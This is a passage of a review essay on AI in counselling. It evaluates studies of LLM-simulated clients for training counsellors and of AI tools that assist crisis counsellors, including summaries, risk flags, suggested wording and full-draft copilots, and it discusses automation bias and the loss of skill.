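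CARE adds rules about how the client should behave. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) used simulated clients that experienced counsellors had designed from difficult cases in their own work. GPT-4o played each client using principles the counsellors supplied, such as that the client should respond to encouragement with hesitation, be reluctant to open up, and not recognise his or her own problems too readily. Without such rules, a model may describe a client's emotions in formal, diagnostic language. Louie and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found a simulated patient inauthentic for this reason.

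CARE also comments on the trainee's messages. A second model, trained on feedback that psychotherapy supervisors helped to design, labels what she did well and what she could improve. For a weak message, it also explains what the goal should be at that point in the conversation and offers a different wording. The trainee sees the feedback only after sending her message, so she has to find her own words first. VirCo provides AI feedback at the end of a session, and students can also ask their trainer or one another for comments.

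### Keeping the client in role

A simulated client has to stay in character even when the trainee says something foolish. To test this, Rudolph and colleagues wrote 164 test cases for VirCo, about a third of them with unusual or hostile messages from the counsellor. In one, the counsellor asked what the longest river in the world is, and in another, the counsellor suggested that a mother lock her son in until he told the truth.

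Three human raters judged 85% to 95% of the client's replies coherent with the conversation and 80% to 90% consistent with the persona. The client ran on Vicuna, a small open model that is now well out of date, so current models should do better. But the test covered only single replies, and Rudolph and colleagues suspect that the client would stay in role less well over a series of hostile messages.

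A recurring fault was the simulated clients' lack of emotion. When the counsellor told one client to get out of the chat if the counselling didn't help, the client replied, "Okay, thanks for the help." A real person would probably be hurt or angry, and a trainee who has been rude needs to see that reaction to recognise her mistake.

### The gains credited to VirCo and Patient-Ψ

Steigerwald and colleagues report that supervisors rated VirCo 83% clinically plausible, and that trainees refined their reflections and summaries over three practice consultations. (A reflection restates something the client has said or implied.) They also report that Patient-Ψ improved the accuracy of trainees' case conceptualisation by 18% in a controlled laboratory study.

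*PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, measured training effectiveness only by the improvements participants perceived in themselves after two sessions, so the Patient-Ψ figure can't be a measured gain in accuracy. The paper leaves objective measurement of skill to future trials.

VirCo's 83% is a rating of the client, and Rudolph and colleagues rated the client's replies, so neither result is evidence that students learned anything. Better reflections over three consultations would be evidence of learning, but Steigerwald and colleagues mention no comparison group, and people taking a counselling course may improve over three sessions whatever they practise on. In April 2026, Louie and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether training with model-simulated clients improves novices' skills.

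### A randomised trial of practice and feedback

Louie and colleagues ran such a test with 94 novices in the United States and Britain. The participants had a background in psychology, counselling, social work or nursing, and less than a year of counselling experience. Each had one 75-minute session by video call. After a five-minute tutorial, they chatted for ten minutes with one simulated client, practised for 20 minutes with a second, and chatted for ten minutes with a third. The researchers randomly chose who would receive CARE's feedback during the practice.

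The first client was a man who felt lonely over the winter holidays. The second was a veteran in court-mandated therapy who wanted to reconnect with his children, and the third was a young adult with low mood whose parents favoured her sibling. Software classified every message participants sent in the first and last chats. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of messages that showed each skill, with the effect size in brackets.

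| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (d = −0.52) | +5.4 (d = 0.23) | 15 (d = 0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (d = 0.18) | +3.7 (d = 0.32) | 2.3 (d = 0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (d = 0.12) | +6.6 (d = 0.36) | 4.1 (d = 0.22) |
| Suggestions needing improvement | −5.9 (d = −0.39) | −5.5 (d = −0.28) | 0.4 (d = 0.02) |

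The gap in empathy is the strongest result. Feedback was the only planned difference between the groups, and the group that received it ended with much higher empathy.

The evidence on reflections and questions is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Both skills improved in the feedback group, but they also rose slightly with practice alone, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The researchers also planned 21 comparisons, enough that one or two may look significant by luck, and used a standard correction for this. If the correction is applied to all 21 together, the feedback group's gains in the two skills are no longer significant, but the fall in empathy and the gap in empathy between the groups still are.

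Trainees who practised without feedback became less empathetic, which Louie and colleagues attribute to how the simulated clients behaved. The clients were instructed to resist suggestions, so trainees in both groups learned to make fewer bad ones. But the clients did not respond differently to empathetic and unempathetic messages, so trainees without feedback gradually gave empathy less priority. The researchers add that the last client was less open about emotions than the earlier ones, which encouraged trainees to ask for information instead.

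If the last client did have this effect, some of the fall may not be due to the practice. Everyone met the three clients in the same order, and no group skipped the practice, so the trial can't separate the effects of 20 minutes' practice and a less open client. The comparison between the groups doesn't have this problem, because both met the same clients.

The researchers trained the feedback model and the scoring software on the same collection of expert-annotated conversations, so the feedback group had spent 20 minutes learning the standard by which it would be scored. This is not a problem if the experts were right about good counselling, but independent raters with their own idea of empathy might have found a smaller gap.

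The trainees' own impressions were a poor guide to their performance. In the practice-alone group, confidence in listening, reflecting feelings and asking open questions rose (d = 0.44) while measured empathy fell. Nearly half of that group said they had used suggestions well in the final chat, compared with 14% of the feedback group. This is a good reason not to rely on perceived improvements like those in the Patient-Ψ study.

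The final chat took place minutes after the practice and was with another simulated client. Louie and colleagues did not test whether any improvement lasted or carried over to real clients.

### Why simulated clients are too alike

Twenty people with depression will have many different combinations of symptoms. One can't sleep and has lost interest in everything, while another sleeps well but feels worthless. A simulator should prepare trainees for this variety, and a convincing transcript from one simulated client doesn't show that it will.

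*The Average Patient* (2026), published in November, tests for variety directly. The researchers had 17 language models complete eight questionnaires in the role of people with psychiatric symptoms. They then compared the answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. They defined diversity at a given total as the expected item-by-item distance between two respondents:

D(t) = E( |X₁ − Y₁| + |X₂ − Y₂| + … + |Xₖ − Yₖ| )

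Here X and Y are the answers of two respondents drawn at random from those with total t, k is the number of items, and E is the average over all such pairs.

Two people can both score 18 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire with different answers. Suppose one answers 2 to all nine items, and the other answers 3 to six items and 0 to the other three. Their answers differ by 1 point on six items and by 2 points on three, so the distance between them is 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12. If every simulated client with a total of 18 answered 2 to every item, the diversity at that total would be zero.

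Matching people on their total scores matters because a mildly depressed person and a severely depressed person will differ on most items. Without matching, a simulator could appear varied only because some of its clients were more ill than others.

Real respondents' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as those of the simulated clients, depending on the model and questionnaire. Simulated clients with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24 reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of responses, while only about half of real people with the same totals report all eight.

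Even people who fake an injury leave some symptoms out. The paper uses data from a study in which uninjured students pretended to have been injured to get lower tuition fees. They answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, while the models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often. Only 39 students were faking, but the gap is large.

The researchers attribute this to the model giving each symptom the level typical of the condition and severity in its prompt. A model prompted with "moderate depression" tends to answer 2 to almost every question. This makes the client too uniform and too ill, since nine answers of 2 add up to 18, while the moderate range is 10 to 14. The median total for clients labelled "moderate" was 17.

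The paper also calculates how much simulated clients could differ. Their answers can vary only through information in the persona that affects them, or through randomness in the answers themselves. A persona that names one of four severities contains at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, enough to distinguish four clients. A set of 400 different client descriptions provides up to log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits, enough for each client to answer differently. But when the models played 400 such clients, only 43% to 68% of their PHQ-9 answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% among real people. The extra detail had little effect on the symptoms the models reported.

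Telling a model that people with equally severe symptoms differ helped only slightly, as did adding a biography. Adding random noise to the answers would make the clients more varied but not more realistic, because real symptoms tend to occur in groups, which noise would not reproduce.

A better remedy was to give the model a real person's questionnaire answers as private background and let it put them into words. In simulated interviews, this restored half to two-thirds of the variation in the real profiles. The simulated clients still overstated their symptoms. When a symptom was marked as present on "several days" in a profile, human raters who read the interview scored that symptom higher in 75% of cases.

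Simulated clients who are too alike could teach trainees not to ask about symptoms. In interviews with clients who had only a severity label, almost no symptom was ever absent, so a trainee who assumed that every depressed client sleeps badly would rarely be wrong. This effect on trainees is an inference, because the researchers tested only assessment software. They also used published personas without the rest of the simulators they came from, so a full system like CARE, with clients written by experts, may do better. None of the 17 models was among the strongest available by November, although larger models from the same family did not reliably produce more varied clients. Still, the remedy needs only nine numbers per client, so developers have little reason to wait for better evidence of harm.

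### Clients who agree too easily

A simulated client can also be too easy to help. In the transcripts that nine students sent to Akkurt and colleagues, the simulated client tended to agree with the student. Akkurt and colleagues also describe a comparison in which simulated clients disclosed their problems quickly and in an orderly way, so counsellors mostly reflected facts back to them. Human role-players took longer to clarify what was wrong, and the counsellor had to guide the conversation more actively.

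Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Clients Stop Following* that many simulated clients who resist at first become compliant after only a few turns, which creates an illusion of therapeutic progress. A trainee may think she has won the client's trust when she has only kept the conversation going.

Telling the model to resist isn't enough to solve this. CARE's clients turned down advice so consistently that one participant, who had experience with substance use, thought they were stuck in a loop. The participant said most real people would call the third or fourth suggestion a good idea just to make the counsellor stop. Trainees need to learn to recognise that kind of agreement, and they won't if the client refuses everything.

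*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulated client's resistance depend on what the counsellor does. It divides the client's history into separate memories and gives each a trust threshold on a scale from 1 to 4. The client's trust starts at 2.5. After each exchange, the software estimates how the counsellor's message affected trust and raises or lowers the score by 0.25 or 0.5. If a memory of childhood rejection has a threshold of 3.5, the client won't reveal it until trust has risen by 1 point, for example through two gains of 0.5 or four of 0.25. If the counsellor asks about it too early, the client may say very little, change the subject or become defensive.

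This design addresses the fault that Louie and colleagues blamed for the fall in empathy, because a message that builds trust now has a visible result. Annotators with a background in psychology rated PatientAct's clients 4.15 out of 5 for realism and Patient-Ψ's 3.52. For quality of resistance, the scores were 3.82 and 3.02.

ResistClient relies on training instead of rules. For *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions and had a language model rewrite some of the client's replies where the counsellor had said something likely to provoke resistance. They then trained a small model on the rewritten sessions and taught it to reason about the client's motives before replying. The simulated clients cooperated in 61% of their replies, compared with 88% for Patient-Ψ. Experts rated their realism at 2.39 out of 3, compared with 1.87 for Patient-Ψ.

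A lower rate of cooperation isn't necessarily more realistic. Another simulator in the same test, which simply made clients less receptive, had a cooperation rate of 62% but scored only 2.01 for realism. Liu and colleagues give no rate for real clients for comparison. A language model also generated most of their resistant replies, because public collections of counselling conversations contain few real examples. Professional counsellors checked the labels, but the simulated difficult clients may still differ from the people a trainee will meet.

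Neither study tested whether practising on a more resistant client makes someone a better counsellor, and such practice might put people off. Some of CARE's users welcomed the resistance as preparation for real work, while others found the clients cold and lost confidence. Letting trainees set the difficulty seems right for voluntary practice, though a trainer may need to step in if someone only chooses easy clients.

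### Stereotyped personas

A simulator can misrepresent a group by ignoring or exaggerating its culture. Akkurt and colleagues found that ChatGPT's client was culturally neutral unless the prompt mentioned culture. Omar's background therefore played little part in his problems, although it might matter a lot to a real student in his position. But if a developer simply adds an ethnicity or religion to the prompt, the model may present it as the cause of all the client's problems.

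Steigerwald and colleagues recognise that developers will find it hard to tell a harmful stereotype from a genuine clinical pattern. Developers could test for stereotypes by changing only the client's background, running the same conversation many times and seeing what else changes. If the client's father becomes strict whenever the client has a foreign surname, the model is probably supplying a stereotype. A single transcript with a strict father wouldn't show this, because some real clients have strict fathers.

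Who writes the personas also matters. A white female therapist in her thirties created CARE's male veteran from her clinical experience. Louie and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may describe clients' problems differently from people who have those problems, and that their scenarios reflect mainly Western mental health care. They suggest having people with lived experience help write the clients. One participant in the trial found it hard to relate to middle-aged white fathers, which is a reason to include clients both like and unlike the trainee.

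Personas also need maintenance. Steigerwald and colleagues want rules for how developers create, validate, update and retire them, so that a harmful portrayal doesn't stay in use for years. A college that buys a simulator should know whom to contact when a trainer finds such a portrayal.

### Automatic grading

Feedback helped in the CARE trial, but any feedback system is based on a view of what good counselling is. CARE teaches client-centred listening, in which the counsellor explores the client's feelings and is careful with advice. This is a reasonable foundation for beginners, but a counsellor trained in CBT may have good reasons to suggest an exercise where a client-centred counsellor would reflect a feeling. A grader designed around only one of these approaches may mark the other as a mistake.

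Several participants thought that CARE's feedback dwelt too much on feelings. The participant with experience of substance use objected to repeated suggestions to show empathy in a case where they would have been calling child protection services. Another received criticism of six messages out of seven, felt that nothing would ever be right for the AI, and worried about turning into an "off the shelf counselor". However, 76% of participants found the feedback constructive and helpful.

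A grader could apply different standards to different schools of therapy. *Can AI train the next generation of counsellors?* (Athanassopoulos, 2026) tested a system that looked for distinct features in transcripts of person-centred therapy, CBT and pluralistic therapy, which adapts to the client's preferences. The results were promising, but Athanassopoulos had written the transcripts, and colleagues from each school had reviewed them. Beginners mix approaches and make mistakes, so their sessions would be harder to classify.

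Language models also make more basic errors as judges. GPT-4 rated only about 70% of VirCo's replies coherent, well below the human raters' figures, mainly because it marked the client's replies down for the counsellor's bad behaviour. On all five measures in the PatientAct study, a GPT-5.4 judge preferred a version without the steps that produce reactions and resistance, while human raters preferred the full system. These judges were assessing clients, but a system that grades trainees must also distinguish what the counsellor did from what the client did.

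Classification errors that are tolerable in research can be unfair to an individual student. The four classifiers in the CARE trial had F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.77. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Many of the mistakes will cancel out over 94 people, but not for one student whose qualification depends on a single chat. VirCo's compulsory tasks count as formal assessments, so a human trainer should decide the mark and students should be able to challenge it. The EU's AI Act also has rules for AI that assesses students.

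### Who may see a trainee's records

A simulator is useful partly because a trainee can try something she suspects is a bad idea and see what happens. She is less likely to do this if she thinks an examiner is reading. Steigerwald and colleagues say that educators should see practice transcripts and skill scores only under an explicit agreement, and that employers and licensing bodies should have no unauthorised access. They also warn that old records could come up in a legal case.

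VirCo hosts both voluntary exercises and assessed tasks, which is convenient but makes it important to keep their records separate. The college could sensibly keep assessed chats for as long as its appeal rules require and let students delete everything else. If a trainer can see the voluntary exercises, students should know before they start.

The company that supplies the model may see the conversations too. The students in Akkurt and colleagues' study used ChatGPT accounts and emailed their transcripts to the research team. CARE's feedback model can run in a private environment, but its simulated clients depend on OpenAI's service, so the trainee's messages still leave the institution. Those messages can be personal, because trainees sometimes draw on their own lives when they try to empathise. A college could avoid the problem by running an open model on its own computers. Compressing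 the model makes this more affordable by reducing the memory it needs, and Rudolph and colleagues found that compression caused little or no loss in the quality of the client's replies.

Simulated clients can also put real clients' privacy at risk. The experts who created VirCo's personas drew on documented email counselling sessions and posts in public forums. If a client's combination of problems is unusual, a relative or former counsellor could recognise her even under a different name. Developers therefore have to alter her circumstances without making the case implausible. Symptom profiles from anonymous public surveys carry much less risk, because each contains only nine questionnaire answers and no details of the person's life.

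### Preparation or replacement

Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that simulators might work best for building basic skills before a trainee meets real clients. The evidence supports this use if the simulator gives feedback and a human trainer reviews some sessions. Participants in Akkurt and colleagues' study also saw the simulator as a supplement to live practice, and some said it made them less nervous about working with clients. But only nine of the 212 students invited submitted a transcript and only four gave interviews, so those who took part were probably the more enthusiastic students.

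There is a reasonable case for replacing some role play between students with simulated clients. A classmate may be a poor actor, go easy on a friend, or know no more about counselling than the trainee. Students on a distance course may otherwise get no practice at all. Louie and colleagues note that their feedback group's gains in reflections and questions were similar in size to those in a study of human supervision during role play. The studies used different measures, so the similarity doesn't show that the methods are equally good, but it makes the replacement worth testing.

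Students also learn something from playing the client, such as how it feels when a counsellor offers advice too soon. A course would lose this if it replaced all its role play with simulated clients, but not if it replaced only some of the early, repetitive exercises.

The case for using simulated clients instead of supervised work with real ones is much weaker. Nobody has shown that skills learned on a simulator carry over to real clients, and a simulator can't teach a trainee how she reacts when her mistake has hurt somebody. A supervisor who watches her with real clients can also notice problems that no developer thought to include in a simulated client.

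A better trial would last a whole term and randomly assign students to ordinary role play or to a course in which a simulator with feedback replaced some of the role play. Raters who didn't know which course each student had taken would then score the students' sessions with consenting real clients, or with trained actors if that was too risky. Until there is such evidence, training courses should treat simulator time as extra practice and not count it towards the supervised client hours a trainee needs to qualify.

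## AI tools that assist the counsellor

AI tools for counsellors range from software that files the notes after a conversation to software that writes every word the client reads. The more directly a tool's output reaches the client, the less the counsellor has to do to pass on a mistake. A counsellor can pass on a mistake in a drafted message just by pressing send, while a mistake in the notes does harm only if someone later reads it, believes it and acts on it.

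### Records, summaries and risk flags

Crisis counsellors spend a lot of time taking and cross-checking notes while supporting someone. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* points out that this adds to their mental load, so record-keeping is an obvious place to start using AI. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes an early test of AI summaries in software for child helplines. Counsellors rated the summaries highly accurate, and supervisors found that records became more consistent across counsellors.

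The counsellor who has just finished the conversation is the best person to check the summary, because she remembers what was said. She needs to do this before filing it, since a colleague who takes over the case next week will have only the summary. She needs to look for omissions as well as errors. She will probably notice an invented detail, but she may not notice that a remark about saved-up tablets has been left out, because the summary still reads well without it.

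Risk flags can remind a counsellor to ask about suicide during the conversation. Guidelines recommend at least three questions for assessing suicide risk, but crisis services follow them very inconsistently, according to *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling*. To keep the judgement her own, the counsellor has to treat a flag as a reason to ask, and never assume that a client is safe because no flag has appeared. This takes discipline, because acute risk is rare enough that most flags are false, and a counsellor who has dismissed several in a row will be inclined to dismiss the next.

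Some tools rank messages before any counsellor has read them. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a project to sort waiting messages by urgency instead of order of arrival. In 2020, the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline answered only 30% of chats and 56% of texts, so sorting could get help to the people in most danger. But if the software wrongly ranks someone as non-urgent, she goes to the back of a queue in which many people never get an answer. No human has judged her message, so this is more like a bot's decision than help for a counsellor. A service could limit the harm by reserving some of its capacity for whoever has waited longest.

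### Hypotheses and suggested methods

CAIA, the Nuremberg group's tool for email counselling, also interprets the case. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein et al., 2026) reports a four-week field test with 34 professional counsellors in Germany. Nine were experienced in family and youth counselling, 14 were experienced in addiction counselling, and 11 had just finished a course in online counselling. Thirteen trained students played the clients, improvising from case descriptions. The test produced 36 email threads with 321 messages.

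Five of CAIA's seven functions extract information. They write a subject line, list what the client wants from counselling, summarise each message, describe the client's current circumstances and draw a diagram of the people in the client's life. The other two are interpretive. One offers hypotheses about what is going on between those people, and the other suggests methods for the next reply, such as a question or an exercise. None of the seven functions writes the reply. Apart from the subject line, their output stays in closed panels beside the emails until the counsellor opens one.

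Counsellors opened the method suggestions most often (190 of 1,128 recorded openings, or 17%), followed by the hypotheses (178). The lead was modest, as the message summaries accounted for 15%. The difference was clearer while counsellors were writing, with an interpretive panel open in 26% of writing sessions and an information panel in 18%, though the logs don't record whether counsellors were reading the open panel.

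Some of this interest probably came from the test itself, because the researchers had asked counsellors to explore the tools and record their opinions. The hypotheses drew seven negative comments and three positive ones. Steigerwald and colleagues suggest that even hypotheses the counsellors disagreed with made them think. This may be right, but people who have agreed to test a function will also open a poor one to criticise it. The study measured use and acceptance, and with students as clients it could not show whether anyone in difficulty got better help.

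The diagram of the client's relationships received the worst feedback, with 14 negative comments and one positive. Counsellors reported that it gave people the wrong roles and showed the same institution twice. They also found statements in other panels that had no basis in the client's messages. CAIA ran on a small Mistral model from 2025, so a current model should make fewer of these errors.

Many of the extracted facts are easy to check because CAIA links them to the passage in the client's email, but hypotheses are harder. Suppose the software proposes that a teenager's drinking keeps his parents from arguing. The emails may make this plausible, but only the family can confirm it. The counsellor should think of at least one other explanation and put the idea to the client as a question. Otherwise the hypothesis may determine what she asks next, and she will mostly hear answers that fit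 it. It would also help if she read the email and formed her own view before opening the panel.

### Suggested wording

A tool at the Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention shows counsellors what other counsellors wrote in similar situations. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that it searches 3,816 past chats that clients had rated positively and displays the five closest matches. The developers disabled copy and paste so that counsellors would put the suggestions into their own words. The helpline's staff had a say in the design, and CWI's *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services* reports that most preferred a less specific example from a real conversation to tailored AI help of unknown origin.

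The researchers randomly assigned 27 counsellors to have access to the tool and 21 to work without it. After each shift, counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had been able to handle difficult situations. The average was 7.5 with the tool and 7.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for 74 participants, so the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. They did not measure what happened to clients.

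The record of how counsellors used the tool is more informative. They consulted it 152 times, not counting greetings and goodbyes, but it could have helped in only 64 of these cases. In the other 88, they had often already sent their reply. The researchers judged that the tool had offered something usable in 53 of the 64 cases. Of those 53, counsellors adopted a suggestion in 15, borrowed parts of one in 21 and wrote something else in 17.

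Salmi and colleagues attribute the late consultations to unfamiliarity with the tool or lack of trust in it, and note that consulting it late defeats its purpose. A late consultation doesn't help the waiting client, but comparing one's own reply with a good example afterwards is a sensible way to learn.

HAILEY suggests edits to a message the helper is already writing. If someone types "Don't worry!", it might suggest "It must be a real struggle!" instead. HAILEY's developers tested it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with 300 users of TalkLife, a large peer-support platform. *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported a 19.6% increase in empathy. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average reply scored 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it, a small effect size of 0.24.

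Software assigned those scores, which is a weakness because the developers had trained HAILEY's model to increase the empathy a message expresses, and an automatic score may reward the same phrases. Human judges provide better evidence. Other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups and preferred the assisted reply 47% of the time and the unassisted reply 37% of the time.

Participants in the trial replied to old TalkLife posts outside the platform, so no real help-seekers took part. The researchers had also filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm. In their ethical analysis of the three uses, Steigerwald and colleagues cite the trial as evidence of what HAILEY does during live conversations, but it didn't include any. The trial is also weak evidence about professionals, because the participants were peer supporters and the gain was largest, at 39%, among those who said they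 found it hard to write supportive replies.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that people did not rely too heavily on HAILEY, since only 2.6% consulted it for every post and always used its suggestions. But the task lasted about half an hour, and heavy reliance might take months to develop.

Anyone who accepts an edit from a tool like HAILEY has to check that the new sentence is true of them. A counsellor can fairly write "It must be a real struggle" only if she understands what the struggle is. One participant complained that the suggestions were consistently written as if the participant had been through the same thing as the person they were answering. If a counsellor hasn't had that experience and accepts such a suggestion without thinking, she tells the client something false about her own life.

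### Complete drafts on an Indian crisis line

The largest study of complete drafts comes from a WhatsApp crisis line run by the Vandrevala Foundation in India. In March 2025, the service gave its counsellors, who now number more than 200, an optional "copilot" that writes a whole reply on request. Counsellors can send, edit or discard the draft. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the copilot's first seven months, using 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors who used it, a survey of 56 counsellors, 20 interviews and eight sessions observing a counsellor at work.

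Counsellors substantially edited 27,778 of the drafts, or 29.5%. The other 70.5% includes both drafts they rejected and drafts they sent almost unchanged. The paper does not separate the two, so it doesn't show how often counsellors sent a draft unchanged, let alone without reading it.

The researchers measured edits with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share, and treated anything above 0.9 as essentially unedited. This definition of a substantial edit can miss important changes. If a 40-word draft asks whether the client has thought about hurting herself and the counsellor changes "hurting" to "killing", the score is about 0.93. The message counts as unedited, although the counsellor has turned a vague question into a direct one about suicide.

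A language model sorted the substantial edits into types, and a message could have more than one. Counsellors had removed a question in 55% of edited messages, reworded one in 26%, and made the message more specific in 17%. Many of the edits were about timing, which is a large part of counselling skill. When the researchers watched counsellors work, some cut or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client lead. In interviews and the survey, counsellors complained that the copilot moved on to solutions and coping techniques too soon.

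Counsellors removed expressions of empathy from 33% of the messages they edited and added them to only 7%. Yet in the survey's open questions, they mentioned empathetic replies more often than any other benefit. The drafts may usefully remind them to be kind but contain more sympathy than a conversation needs. A tool that adds a sympathetic phrase to every message could raise its empathy score while making the conversation worse. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults with suicidal thoughts typically linked their bad experiences to counsellors who seemed robotic or whose replies did not fit them.

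All but one of the 56 counsellors surveyed rated the copilot helpful or extremely helpful, and the other chose "somewhat helpful". Most agreed that it helped them frame sentences (84%), made them more efficient (80%), reduced their stress (79%) and improved their skills (70%). However, the survey included only counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, so it left out those who never tried it or who disliked it and stopped within a few weeks.

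Interviewees raised many more doubts.

| Concern | Mentioned in open survey answers (56 people) | Mentioned in interviews (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 11% | 90% |
| Drafts sound robotic | 21% | 75% |
| Becoming dependent | 7% | 65% |
| Losing skills | 5% | 55% |
| Repetitive drafts | 23% | 55% |
| Confidentiality | 7% | 50% |
| Drafts miss the context | 18% | 40% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. Survey respondents had to think of concerns themselves and write them down, while interviewers had up to an hour to explore them. The researchers also deliberately interviewed some people who didn't use the copilot, and counted a concern if any of three coders found it in the transcript. The true figures for the whole service probably lie between those in the two columns.

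Opinions also varied with experience. Nine of the 20 counsellors with less than six months' experience agreed that the copilot helped keep clients physically safe, compared with six of the seven who had more than three years. One new counsellor, who took one client at a time, said that in a high-risk case they could write a better reply than the one they would be waiting for from the copilot. A veteran who often handled three clients at once valued the copilot's suggestions for extra safety checks. The groups are small, but the pattern is worth following up because a service might assume that beginners need the tool most in a crisis.

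Several interviewees said that a draft had helped them notice something they had missed. One had not noticed that a client's husband was absent until the copilot pointed it out, and this changed their whole view of the case. However, 70% of interviewees had cut back on using the copilot after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) found that clients at this helpline also suspected this in 1.5% of chats held without AI.

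The study found that most counsellors who kept using the copilot liked it, but it did not measure whether clients felt better, were safer or were more satisfied. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention earlier work at the same helpline in which counsellors with the copilot did better on 23 measures of quality. They give no reference or figures, so it is hard to know how much weight that work deserves. One author works for the foundation that runs the helpline.

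### When approval becomes automation

A counsellor makes the important decision herself when she decides what a reply should do before looking for a draft that does it. If she reads the draft first and accepts it because she sees nothing wrong, she has left most of that decision to the model, even if she sends the same words.

Caseload strongly influences which of these happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that each client writes once every two minutes, and that a counsellor needs 15 seconds to read a message and 45 to write a reply. At a minute per message, she can keep up with two chats. If instead of writing the reply she reads a draft in 10 seconds and corrects it in 15, each message takes 40 seconds and she can manage three chats. If the service then gives her four, she has 30 seconds per message. Reading the client's message leaves 15 seconds for a draft that needs 25, so she must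 either keep clients waiting or stop checking drafts properly.

Nobody in this example has decided to automate the service, and its policy may still require a human to approve every message. In their ethical analysis, Steigerwald and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages uncritical acceptance, which is the form automation bias would take here. The Indian study suggests that drafts may contain more errors when counsellors are under pressure and least able to check them. In interviews, 85% of counsellors mentioned mental overload as a reason for using the copilot, and some reported that its content was less accurate when they were handling several cases at once.

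Better models make fewer mistakes, but a counsellor who has just seen 200 good drafts has little reason to read the next one closely. Better models therefore improve safety only if errors fall faster than the counsellor's attention does.

Automation bias isn't inevitable, though. The Dutch counsellors often ignored usable suggestions, and the Indian counsellors rewrote tens of thousands of drafts. A service needs to measure what its own staff do, but the share of drafts they accept is a poor measure of how well they review them. If 5% of drafts are bad, a counsellor who rejects exactly those and one who rejects 5% at random will both accept 95%.

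A better test is to give counsellors some drafts that are known to be bad and count how many they stop. A service shouldn't do this with real clients, but it could use simulated ones and vary the number of simultaneous chats to find the point at which counsellors begin to miss errors. That number of chats would be a sensible upper limit.

### Losing the ability to work alone

Even a counsellor who checks every AI draft may lose skill, because checking a reply takes different abilities from writing one. Pham and colleagues cite research linking routine AI assistance with a decline in what clinicians can do without it, including a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. That study was observational, so something other than the AI may have contributed to the decline.

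Colonoscopy is also an imperfect analogy. Finding a growth on a screen is a narrow visual task, and a hospital can count how many each doctor finds. Counselling involves many skills, and some, such as choosing when to stay silent, may not suffer if software helps with phrasing. But counsellors have no similar count of their successes, so a decline in their skills would be harder to notice.

Most of the Indian counsellors said the copilot had improved their skills, and one said it reminded them to show empathy when they were rushing. But over half of the interviewees worried about losing skills. One feared being unprepared for a move to phone calls, where there would be no time to ask for a draft, and another refused to use the copilot because they wanted to learn the work themselves.

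Self-reports can't establish whether using the tool improves or weakens counsellors' skills. The trial of the training simulator CARE showed that people can become more confident while their measured empathy falls. The survey also asked whether skills had improved but not whether they had declined. A service would have to assess counsellors' unaided work before and after months of using the tool, and compare any change with that of colleagues who had not used it.

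Relying on drafts is probably riskier for beginners than for veterans. An experienced counsellor who uses drafts may lose some fluency, but a beginner may never acquire it, and then cannot tell a good draft from a bad one. New counsellors could reasonably write their own replies for the first few months and get feedback afterwards. But beginners also find the work most stressful. In the survey, 85% of those with less than six months' experience said the copilot reduced their stress, compared with four of the seven veterans. A service that withholds drafts from beginners should therefore give them fewer clients or more human support.

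### Designs that leave more to the counsellor

Pham and colleagues conclude that asking counsellors to approve or edit complete drafts may favour efficiency at the expense of their engagement with the client. They suggest several alternatives:

- The software could give a short nudge or a safety flag.
- It could offer part of a reply, such as one empathetic sentence.
- A service could limit how many drafts a counsellor may request in a conversation.
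- It could also allow drafts only in certain phases of the conversation.

Nudges would preserve much of what counsellors valued. The counsellor who had overlooked the absent husband needed only a note that the client hadn't mentioned him, and could then have decided whether and how to ask. Partial suggestions would help someone who was stuck for a phrase. Neither is likely to save as much time as a complete draft, and nobody has established how much less efficient a service would be. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) argues that crisis counselling should put human care before efficiency. That is easier to accept when a service can answer everyone. If half the people who write get no reply, the time saved by drafts could let counsellors help more of them.

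With a fixed limit on drafts, a counsellor could use them up before the most difficult moment. Restricting drafts by phase of the conversation seems more promising. Since counsellors often remove the copilot's early questions anyway, a service could turn drafts off for the first few messages, while the client explains what is wrong.

Software could also require the counsellor to type a few words about what the reply should do, such as "ask about the tablets", before it shows her a draft. The model would write only that. This would take a few seconds and leave the main decision with her. It would also make mistakes easier to spot, because she could compare the draft with her own instruction. None of the trials described here tested this arrangement, although HAILEY was similar in that it worked on what the helper had already written.

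The Dutch helpline's ban on copying and pasting is a simpler way to slow counsellors down. They could still adopt a suggestion by retyping it, but retyping a sentence makes it likely that they have read it.

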